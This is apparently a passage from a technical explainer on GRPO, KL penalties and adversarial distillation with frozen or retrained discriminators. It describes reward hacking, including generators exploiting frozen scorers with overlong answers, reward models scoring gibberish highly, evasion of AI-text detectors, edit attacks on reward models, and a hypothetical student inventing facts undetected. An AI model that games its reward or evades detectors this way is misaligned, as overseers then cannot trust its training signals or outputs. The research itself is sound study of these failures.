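Clipping matters when the training step reuses the same texts for several updates. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the generator wrote it. If the text has a positive advantage, the objective rewards raising that probability up to 0.12. Beyond that point the clipped term is constant, so its gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the objective rewards lowering the probability to 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping doesn't apply when the probability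 has moved the wrong way. If a token in a text with a negative advantage has risen to 0.15, for instance, the gradient still lowers it. In *DeepSeekMath*, the generator made only one update per batch of texts, so the ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect.

The last term is the KL penalty, with strength β. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as *q* − log *q* − 1, where *q* is the token's probability under the fixed reference model divided by its probability under the generator. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the generator has doubled a token's probability relative to the reference model, *q* is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. Multiplied by *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the penalty for that token is less than 0.01, while advantages are around 1. The penalty therefore restrains the generator only weakly until the two models differ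 on many tokens.

In the standard version of GRPO, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty is a separate term in the loss, as above. Damani and colleagues instead subtract it from the reward. GRPO then centers and rescales the combined score, so the penalty can change which text in a group scores highest.

### Small differences, full-sized updates

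Dividing by the standard deviation has an odd consequence, which shows up when we compare two groups of four texts:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.0707 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |
| 0.501, 0.500, 0.499, 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000707 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |

In the first group the best text is 0.1 above the mean, and 0.1/0.0707 is 1.41. In the second it is only 0.001 above the mean, but the standard deviation is also a hundred times smaller. The division cancels the size of the differences and keeps only their proportions. (This uses the convention in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026), which averages the squared deviations over all *G* texts. Averaging over *G* − 1 gives ±1.22.)

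Software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.000001 has no visible effect here, while 0.0001 lowers the second group's advantages to ±1.24. The four lighthouse stories, with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, have advantages of −0.69, −0.69, −0.34 and +1.71. One of those stories scored far above the rest, while the texts with scores around 0.500 were nearly tied, yet the two updates are of similar size. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the advantages in a group of only two texts are always +1 and −1, so they depend only on which text scored higher.

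A verifier rarely causes this problem. If all the programs in a group pass their tests, or all fail, their scores are identical, the advantages are zero, and the prompt has no effect. A discriminator's scores are decimals that almost never tie, so nearly every prompt produces a full-sized update, even when the discriminator can't really tell the texts apart.

The harm depends on where the small differences in score come from. If they are random, they push the generator in different directions on different prompts and mostly cancel, though they make training noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise in the reward, the error in a prompt's update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound.

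If the small differences are systematic, they don't cancel. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus up to 0.3 for length. When every answer in a group was wrong, the rewards differed only by length, and the division turned those differences into advantages of about ±1.4 in favor of the shortest wrong answer. The model started with about 72 percent of its answers correct. After 40 steps, four runs ended between 0 and 25 percent, with answers a few tokens long, while a run without the division stayed at 72 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems ended at 0 percent with the division and 67.5 percent without it. Most of these variants had a single run, and the length term was written by hand. Still, the division would amplify a discriminator's slight bias toward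 short texts in the same way. When the reward favored long wrong answers instead, accuracy held up, presumably because padding doesn't delete the answer.

The same problem occurs in image generation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call it an "illusory advantage" and blame it for pictures becoming unnaturally dark or oversaturated while their scores keep rising. They replace each image's score with the share of the group's other images that it beats in direct comparison. This method still ranks images that are nearly tied, so it helps only to the extent that direct comparisons are more reliable than small score differences, as they argue.

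Dividing by the group's standard deviation can still improve results. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, with rewards based on which titles Reddit users had suggested. They prove that when the reward is the share of users who named a title, a film that one user in 40 named can get the same advantage as a film that all 40 named. However, they call this a worst case, and the division improved results in their runs with a 2-billion-parameter model.

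GRPO's division also eases an old problem of text GANs, in which an overly strong discriminator scores every generated text close to zero. Plain REINFORCE gets almost no training signal from scores of 0.002 and 0.001, while GRPO turns them into a clear preference. But Lu and colleagues give an example with scores of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵, where even a constant of 0.0001 in the denominator is large enough to make the difference negligible. Rescaling by rank, as LeakGAN did, would have preserved it. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), many implementations of GRPO still divide by default, so readers of a discriminator-training result should check which version the researchers ran.

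### One score for every word

All the tokens in a text share one advantage, so every token in the winning lighthouse story gets +1.71, even those in a clumsy sentence, and tokens in the losing stories get a negative advantage even where the writing is good. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Training still works because it repeats over many prompts. A clumsy sentence will appear in both low-scoring and high-scoring stories, so the updates that make it more or less likely largely cancel, while a phrase that raises the score becomes more likely overall. This takes many samples, which is one reason *DeepSeekMath* used 64 texts per prompt. The method also can't separate things that always occur together. *PAPO* (2026) gives the example of a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess that end in the same correct answer. A verifier of final answers scores them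 equally, so both get the same advantage and the update doesn't favor the sound reasoning.

The objective divides by the text's length, |*y*ᵢ|, so it corrects each token of a bad long text less than each token of a bad short one. An advantage of −0.69 weighs ten times as heavily on each token of a 100-token text as on each token of a 1,000-token text. Yu cites earlier work that found GRPO made answers longer, especially wrong ones, and that proposed a corrected version.

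SeqGAN's completions address the credit problem by giving each token its own estimate, but they take too much computation for long texts, with 6,384 completions needed for a single story. *DeepSeekMath* describes a method for mathematics that takes less computation. A second model scores each step of a solution, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. A story has no such obvious steps, and a discriminator trained on whole stories isn't suited to scoring a paragraph. Finer scores can also lead to reward hacking, as *PAPO* found with rewards based only on the steps.

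## Why a generator exploits a frozen discriminator

REINFORCE and GRPO train the generator to do whatever raises the discriminator's score. When the discriminator is frozen, a trick that works keeps working, and each update exaggerates it a little more. Chi and colleagues' student, trained against a frozen discriminator, began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens. It had probably found such a trick, but the length alone doesn't show what went wrong. The discriminator may have learned a shortcut, for example that long answers come from the teacher. The student may have written texts so unlike the training data that their scores were meaningless. Or it may have overshot, producing far too much of a feature that really was more typical of the teacher. Better training data can help with shortcuts and unfamiliar texts, but overshoot happens even with a perfect discriminator.

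### Shortcuts

Suppose a teacher's answers contain more information than the student's and are longer for that reason. Length then predicts who wrote an answer, and it is much easier to detect than information. During training, the student could raise its score just as much by adding words as by adding information, and adding words is easier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this problem in preference reward models, where selecting for length makes answers longer but no better if length and quality go together only because informative answers have both.

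Testing the discriminator on held-out text won't expose the shortcut. It could classify 95 percent of held-out answers correctly using length alone, because the student produced those answers before training. Length stops predicting authorship only when the student starts to exploit it.

Weaker models seem to depend more on such cues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to their starting point, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. The models may have relied on other cues instead, though the result doesn't establish that.

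### Texts unlike the training data

A text that neither source ever produces adds nothing to the discriminator's loss, so training does not constrain the score it gets. The network still outputs a score for such a text, but the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

These arbitrary scores do no harm until a generator is trained to get high ones. Suppose it writes a slightly odd answer that scores well by accident. The update makes similar answers more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, including some that are odder. The highest-scoring of these then set the direction of the next update. The generator needs no information about how the discriminator works. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that even top-ranked reward models can score gibberish above good answers. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*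 reports that language models can also learn to evade detectors of AI-written text.

A shortcut can lead the generator to unfamiliar texts. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better. That stops being true for answers longer than those in the training data, but the score keeps rising. They also report seeing trained models in other experiments write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

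### Overshoot with a perfect discriminator

Suppose the discriminator has neither fault and has learned the exact log-odds between reference text and text from the generator's starting model, π₀, so its score is *r*(*y*) = log[ρ(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]. The researchers freeze it and start training the generator.

Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average score, Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*). This average can't exceed the highest score, and reaches it only if the generator writes nothing but the top-scoring text (or texts, if several tie). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that for a task like translation, one might want only the single best output. But a generator meant to imitate reference text should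 also reproduce its variety.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the objective becomes

J = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)].

To find the policy that maximizes it, define

π∗(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log[π∗(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*. When we substitute this into J, the π₀ terms cancel:

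J = β log *Z* − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π∗(*y*)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the KL divergence between π and π∗, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π∗, and with the perfect discriminator's score it is

π∗(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) [ρ(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]^(1/β).

At β = 1, the π₀ terms cancel and the generator reproduces the reference distribution ρ exactly. A larger β leaves it between π₀ and ρ, and a smaller one takes it past ρ. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with π₀ as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence, so setting β = 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times.

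Suppose the starting model tells half its stories in the first person and half in the third, while people use the first person 60 percent of the time. The perfect scores are log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for a first-person story and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for a third-person one. The trained generator's odds of choosing the first person are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) to 1, which gives:

| Penalty weight β | First-person stories |
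|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% (matches people) |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.04 | 99.996% |

At β = 0.1, the generator writes 98 percent of its stories in the first person. The frozen discriminator still scores first-person stories at 0.18 and third-person ones at −0.22. Those scores were correct for the starting model, which used the first person less often than people do, but the trained generator uses it more often than people do. A perfect discriminator for the trained generator would score first-person stories at about −0.5 and third-person ones at about 3.2.

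Overshoot favors whatever the starting model wrote less often than people do, even if people rarely write it. If the starting model wrote 10 percent of its stories in the third person and people wrote 20 percent of theirs that way, a generator trained with β = 0.1 would write 99.7 percent of its stories in the third person.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula for a finite set of options and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, since every option keeps some probability. That is true, but with β = 0.04, third-person stories keep a probability of only about 1 in 25,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better explanation. It argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

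Overshoot could also explain very long answers. Suppose the starting model's answers average 400 words and the teacher's average 500, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100. A perfect discriminator's score is then (length − 450)/100, which rises without limit as answers get longer, and the trained generator's average length is 400 + 100/β words. That is 500 words at β = 1 but 1,400 at β = 0.1, longer than almost anything the teacher writes. A real discriminator would have no training data at that length, so overshoot, like a shortcut, can lead the generator to texts whose scores are arbitrary.

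The size of the overshoot also depends on the form of the reward. Damani and colleagues reward the discriminator's probability rather than its log-odds. In the first example with the two kinds of story, the ideal probabilities are 0.545 and 0.444, so β = 0.1 gives 73 percent first-person stories, a much smaller overshoot than with log-odds. A β of about 0.25 would match the human share exactly. With many kinds of text, however, generally no single β makes this reward recover the whole reference distribution.

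The analysis so far leaves out GRPO's normalization. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) showed in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO does not settle at π∗ when the penalty is a separate term in the loss. With very large groups and only two kinds of text, the size of the score difference doesn't affect where GRPO settles, just as in groups of two. For the story example, their analysis implies about 85 percent first-person stories at β = 1 and 99.8 percent at β = 0.1, so even β = 1, which should recover human writing, produces too many first-person stories.

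If the penalty is part of the reward, as in Damani and colleagues' version, the balance point stays at π∗. There, every text has the same combined score, so all the advantages are zero. The generator may still have trouble settling at that point, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates large even when the differences in score are tiny.

### The gold-and-proxy experiments

The best measurements of how a learned score fails under optimization come from preference reward models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to track the true quality of a model's answers while the model trained against an imperfect score. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.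 They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

They used two kinds of optimization. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In both, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score, measured from its starting value:

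- best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *b d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy; *a* governs the early gain and *b* the later loss. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-*n* and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less satisfactory near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

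Larger proxies were harder to exploit, and *b* shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data helped a great deal, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

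The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also considered why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy is the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. High proxy scores then come partly from lucky errors. If the noise varies as much as the true score, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point above average in truth. This shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss, so something else must cause the decline. They expect it is mostly the move to unfamiliar texts, which is a reasonable inference, though they did not test it separately.

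Overshoot can't be the cause in this experiment, because a higher gold score is always better. If the proxy matched the gold model perfectly, more optimization would never lower the gold score. A frozen discriminator offers no such guarantee, because once the generator has matched the reference text, raising the discriminator's score no longer brings the output closer to that text. The curves therefore probably understate the problem for discriminators.

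Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of periodically training a new reward model on fresh labels. If the same total distance is split into *k* equal stages, each with a new proxy, their formula gives

*k* × (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*),

a gain of *b d* log *k* over a single frozen proxy. This assumes that the constants stay the same and the distances add up, and they did not run the experiment. They also caution that the curves may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward, which they thought theirs were not.

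### What later work found

The curve does not depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fit methods that train directly on preferences, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and selected among them, either by best-of-*n* or by weighting each answer by exp(*r*/β), the same factor as in π∗.

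They conclude that the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* is well above log *M*, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and risks optimizing the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log *M* by only 40 percent.

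The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold scores and log *M* explained 99.0 percent, while growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57 percent. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human preferences, so it is unclear how well the law applies to reinforcement learning.

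### Adversarially trained scorers as rewards

If unfamiliar texts cause much of the damage, one response is to train the scorer on such texts before training the generator against it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tried this with preference reward models and models that rank search results. During training, they altered each answer with typing errors and misplaced words, with token swaps predicted from the scorer's gradient to raise the score, or with an unrelated sentence. They penalized the scorer whenever it scored the altered version higher than the original. They also trained it on small worst-case shifts in the tokens' numerical representations.

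The test used 100 prompts on which every reward model had ranked a good answer above three bad ones. A search program then edited the bad answers for up to 512 steps to try to get one ranked above the good answer. For the inserted sentences, an attack counted as successful if it raised the good answer's score at all. The table gives the success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

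| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and misplaced words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps from a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Adversarial training helped least against plausible word swaps, which it did not include, but it still raised the average number of steps in a successful attack from 49 to 83. Accuracy on ordinary preference tests barely changed, from 63.3 to 62.9 percent. The researchers stress that no method made the scorers fully robust to any attack. They also tested a family of existing reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that larger ones were not reliably harder to fool. Gao and colleagues' larger proxies did hold up better, but they were tested under optimization by a language model rather than direct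 editing of the text.

In the most relevant test, Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model and against adversarially trained ones, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.01 or 0.02. They first put the reward models' scores on a common scale so that the penalty had a comparable weight in each run. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the trained models' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

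The judge gave higher scores to the models trained against the more robust scorers. The model trained against the medium-strength robust scorer had a win rate over the model trained against the ordinary scorer of 52 percent at β = 0.01 and 53 percent at β = 0.02, counting ties as half. The differences in the judge's scores were statistically significant but small. At β = 0.01, the model trained against the ordinary scorer had a 58 percent win rate over the untrained model, compared with 60 percent for the model trained against the robust scorer. Models trained against robust scorers also tended to stay closer to their starting point.

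Tamber and colleagues interpret this as less reward hacking. The results fit that, but the study used no human judges, and an LLM judge can have the same weaknesses as a reward model.

The method may also need changes before it suits a discriminator. Tamber and colleagues' rule that a typing error must never raise the score makes sense when the score measures quality, but if people make more typing errors than the generator, an error is evidence of a human author. Robustness also doesn't prevent overshoot. A perfect frozen discriminator that resisted every edit would still score first-person stories at 0.18 and third-person ones at −0.22, and at β = 0.1 the generator would write 98 percent of its stories in the first person.

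## Retraining the discriminator while the generator learns

A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding first-person stories even after the generator writes too many of them. Retraining it on the generator's latest stories should correct this, because the ideal score depends on how the reference text compares with the generator's current output. Once the generator writes a larger share of first-person stories than people do, first-person stories score below third-person ones, and the next update moves the generator back toward the third person.

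We can also work out where this process would settle. Against a fixed score *r*, the best policy is proportional to π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Setting *r*(*y*) = log[ρ(*y*)/π(*y*)], where π is the current generator, and solving for π gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(β/(1+β)) ρ(*y*)^(1/(1+β)).

The result always lies between the starting model and the reference text, so the overshoot disappears. A weaker KL penalty now brings the generator closer to the reference text, where with a frozen discriminator it could carry the generator far past it. In the earlier example, where the starting model writes half its stories in the first person and people write 60 percent of theirs that way, the two formulas give:

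| Penalty weight β | First-person stories, frozen discriminator | First-person stories, retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 59.1% |
| 0.04 | 99.996% | 59.6% |

The last column assumes a perfect discriminator and a training process that actually settles, and it leaves out GRPO's rescaling of the scores.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested discriminator retraining on chat models in November 2025 and called their method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's output. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and they collected its answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The students were five open models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion.

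The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with one extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a score. It reads the whole prompt and the whole answer. Training then goes as follows:

1. In a warm-up lasting one pass through the data, fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers and train the discriminator to score those answers above the student's.
2. Take 256 prompts and have the student write eight answers to each.
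3. Score the answers with the discriminator and update the student with GRPO.
4. Pair each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, and update the discriminator with the pairwise loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for two more passes through the data, or about 1,600 updates.

The teacher answers each prompt only once, before training starts. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. If the formula above is a good guide, a weight that low would be very risky with a frozen discriminator.

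For comparison, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned the same students on the teacher's answers for three passes, with no discriminator. GPT-4o then judged all the models. It wrote its own answer to each test prompt and rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The reported score is the student's share of the two ratings, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. On 500 held-out LMSYS prompts the teacher scored 51.7 with answers averaging 329 tokens, and the students scored:

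| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD | Length of GAD answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 395 |

GAD also scored highest for every student on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning helped little and sometimes hurt. The differences are smaller than they may look. If GPT-4o gives its own answer an 8, the increase from 50.6 to 52.1 means the student's rating rose from about 8.2 to 8.7.

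The largest student outscored its teacher on all four sets of prompts. A perfect imitator would only tie with the teacher, so either luck or something besides imitation must have contributed. Length is an obvious candidate. This student's answers were a third longer than the teacher's on the LMSYS prompts and 77 percent longer on Dolly, one of the other sets. The fine-tuned student's answers were within 3 percent of the teacher's length on both, and they shared more short word sequences with the teacher's. On these two simple measures, the student that GPT-4o preferred imitated the teacher less closely.

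Chi and colleagues think that fine-tuning copies local phrasing, while GAD keeps the student's original answer length and picks up the teacher's overall style. But on the LMSYS prompts, the 14-billion-parameter student's average answer grew from 322 tokens before training to 439 after. An ideal discriminator would have penalized the longer answers, but GPT-4o, which was instructed to reward detail, may have scored them higher.

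The choice of checkpoints makes the scores harder to interpret. Chi and colleagues saved each model every 50 steps and reported the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answer length was "within an acceptable range", which they don't define. Picking the highest of dozens of noisy scores favors lucky ones. They applied the rule to every method, so it didn't necessarily favor GAD, but readers can't tell from the final scores how often answer length fell outside that range.

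### The human comparisons and later re-tests

Chi and colleagues also asked people to compare answers to the LMSYS test prompts. They tested three of the GAD students (the two larger Qwen models and the larger Llama), each against its original version and its fine-tuned version. Annotators saw two answers to a prompt and decided whether the GAD student's answer won, tied or lost. The GAD student's answers won more than half the time and lost less than 30 percent of the time in almost all six comparisons.

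This is the best evidence that the gains are more than a quirk of GPT-4o. However, neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of annotators or prompts, or describes any procedure for hiding which model wrote which answer. With 50 percent wins, 20 percent ties and 30 percent losses, the win rate is 60 percent if each tie counts as half a win. The margin of error would be about 12 points over 50 prompts and 4 points over 500. The annotators judged which answer was better and weren't asked to tell the student from GPT-5-Chat, so whether human readers would mistake GAD's output for the teacher's is an open question.

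Two other groups have since trained GAD models, with positive but less impressive results. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four students on four sets of prompts, with an open Qwen model as judge. GAD scored above fine-tuning in 14 of the 16 cases, often by less than a point. Both exceptions involved the smallest student, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues found an average lead of 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and on which of three judges they used. Both groups used GAD as a baseline for their own improvements to it, so they had little reason to make it look good, but their results still suggest that it has a real, modest benefit.

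### Warm-up, loss and size

Chi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time:

| Student | Version | LMSYS | Average of other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7 billion | No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7 billion | Discriminator with 14 billion parameters | 50.5 | 49.9 |
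| 7 billion | Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 3 billion | Full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion | Cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3 billion | Discriminator with 7 billion parameters | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 3 billion | Fine-tuning only | 47.5 | 46.2 |

Leaving out the discriminator's warm-up hurt results the most. The student had already learned from the teacher's answers but the discriminator had learned nothing, and adversarial training ended slightly below plain fine-tuning. Without the student's warm-up, according to Chi and colleagues, the student's and teacher's answers differed so much at first that the discriminator could easily tell them apart.

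The effect of the loss is more surprising, because cross-entropy and the pairwise loss have the same ideal score, apart from a constant for each prompt that GRPO removes. The pairwise loss must therefore help a real network get closer to that ideal. One plausible reason is that it always compares two answers to the same prompt, so the discriminator never has to learn how scores should differ between prompts.

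A larger discriminator didn't help, although Gao and colleagues had found larger frozen reward models harder to exploit. Their models had to withstand optimization without new data, whereas a co-trained discriminator gets new data at every step and so has less need for extra capacity. The extra capacity may also make it too good at telling generated text from human text.

### Frozen against co-trained

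The central experiment in the paper compares GAD with a frozen discriminator. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one pass, trained a discriminator on that student's answers for two, and then froze the discriminator and used its scores as the reward. The answers of up to 1,300 tokens appeared after about 300 steps. That is close to the maximum of 1,536 that the training setup allowed, so the limit may have been all that stopped them from growing further. With a co-trained discriminator they saw no reward hacking over what they call thousands of steps. (The two adversarial passes come to about 1,600.)

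Retraining the discriminator probably explains at least part of this contrast. Once the student writes overlong answers, the discriminator trains on them as negative examples and learns to treat excessive length as a sign that the student wrote the answer. This corrects only the faults that the discriminator can detect.

Suppose the teacher supports its answers with accurate dates and figures, and the student learns to add invented ones. A discriminator built from a 7-billion-parameter model may be unable to distinguish the real ones from the invented ones, so it would keep treating specific details as typical of the teacher, however often the researchers retrained it. GPT-4o might miss many of the same errors and reward the extra detail. The discriminator's and the judge's scores would then both rise while accuracy fell, and answer length might barely change.

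Chi and colleagues looked for hacking in length and GPT-4o's ratings, so they would not have seen this. The human comparisons offer some protection, but annotators who don't look up the dates would miss the errors too. Using a verifier, or regularly fact-checking a sample of answers, would be a better test. The students' longer answers could be a mild case of a hack that neither model corrects.

### A moving target

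Retraining the discriminator changes the score each time the generator changes, so the two models can keep changing in response to each other. Suppose that in each round the discriminator becomes perfect for the current generator, and the generator then trains to the best policy for that score, with β = 0.5. The generator starts with 50 percent first-person stories, while people write 60 percent of theirs in the first person. The generator's share goes to 69 percent after one round, then to 31, 92 and 2 percent. With β = 1, it alternates between 60 and 50 percent forever.

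Smaller updates prevent this, because a generator that takes only a small step before each retraining approaches the balance point gradually. This is a good reason to alternate after every batch, as GAD does. But a real discriminator takes time to learn, so it can still lag behind a generator that changes quickly. In Ma and colleagues' GAD run, the discriminator at times ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, which looks like this kind of lag.

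Retraining can also make the discriminator forget how to detect earlier faults. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that used to invent answers and now refuses to answer. The latest negatives are all refusals, so the discriminator gets little training on invented answers, even though the student could easily start inventing them again.

A perfect discriminator has this problem too. Suppose the teacher invents an answer 1 percent of the time, and the student's rate has fallen from 20 percent to 0.1 percent. An invented answer is now ten times as likely to come from the teacher, so the discriminator should score it log(0.01/0.001) = 2.3. This score rewards the student for inventing answers more often, which is right for a pure imitator because it should make the teacher's mistakes as often as the teacher does. But a large GRPO update could push the student's rate well above 1 percent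 before the discriminator is retrained.

### Keeping old negatives

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues, at Meta AI, proposed keeping some of the student's earlier answers as negatives. If *h*(*y*) is the probability of an answer among the stored ones and λ is their share of the negatives, the discriminator trains against the mixture

*q*(*y*) = (1 − λ) π(*y*) + λ *h*(*y*),

and the ideal score becomes log[ρ(*y*)/*q*(*y*)] plus a constant. With half the negatives from the time when the student invented 20 percent of its answers, *q* is about 0.1 for an invented answer and the score is −2.3 instead of 2.3. The old answers train only the discriminator. The student still learns from its newest answers, as GRPO requires.

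In their example with answers A and B, the teacher gives A 80 percent of the time and the student 20 percent, and with fresh negatives A scores 2.77 above B. If the stored answers are half A and half B, the mixture contains 35 percent A and 65 percent B, and the gap shrinks to log[(0.8/0.35)/(0.2/0.65)] = 2.01. Ma and colleagues see this as protection against overreacting to the student at one moment. In this example GRPO would cancel the effect, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for a gap of 2.77 as for 2.01. As they acknowledge, the pool affects the update only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores. Two kinds of answer have no relative spacing to change, so the pool would affect the update only if it reversed their order, or created or broke a tie.

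Mixing in older negatives also biases the score. If the student has just gone from 50 to 80 percent A, it matches the teacher, so A and B should score equally. But if half the negatives come from the earlier period, A still scores 0.77 higher, and training pushes the student past the teacher. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the score more accurate overall if it reduces random error by more than it adds in bias, but they assume this condition and don't measure it. Their pool limits the bias by holding only 4,096 comparisons, enough for the last 16 updates, but this means it no longer contains failures that the student stopped producing 50 updates ago.

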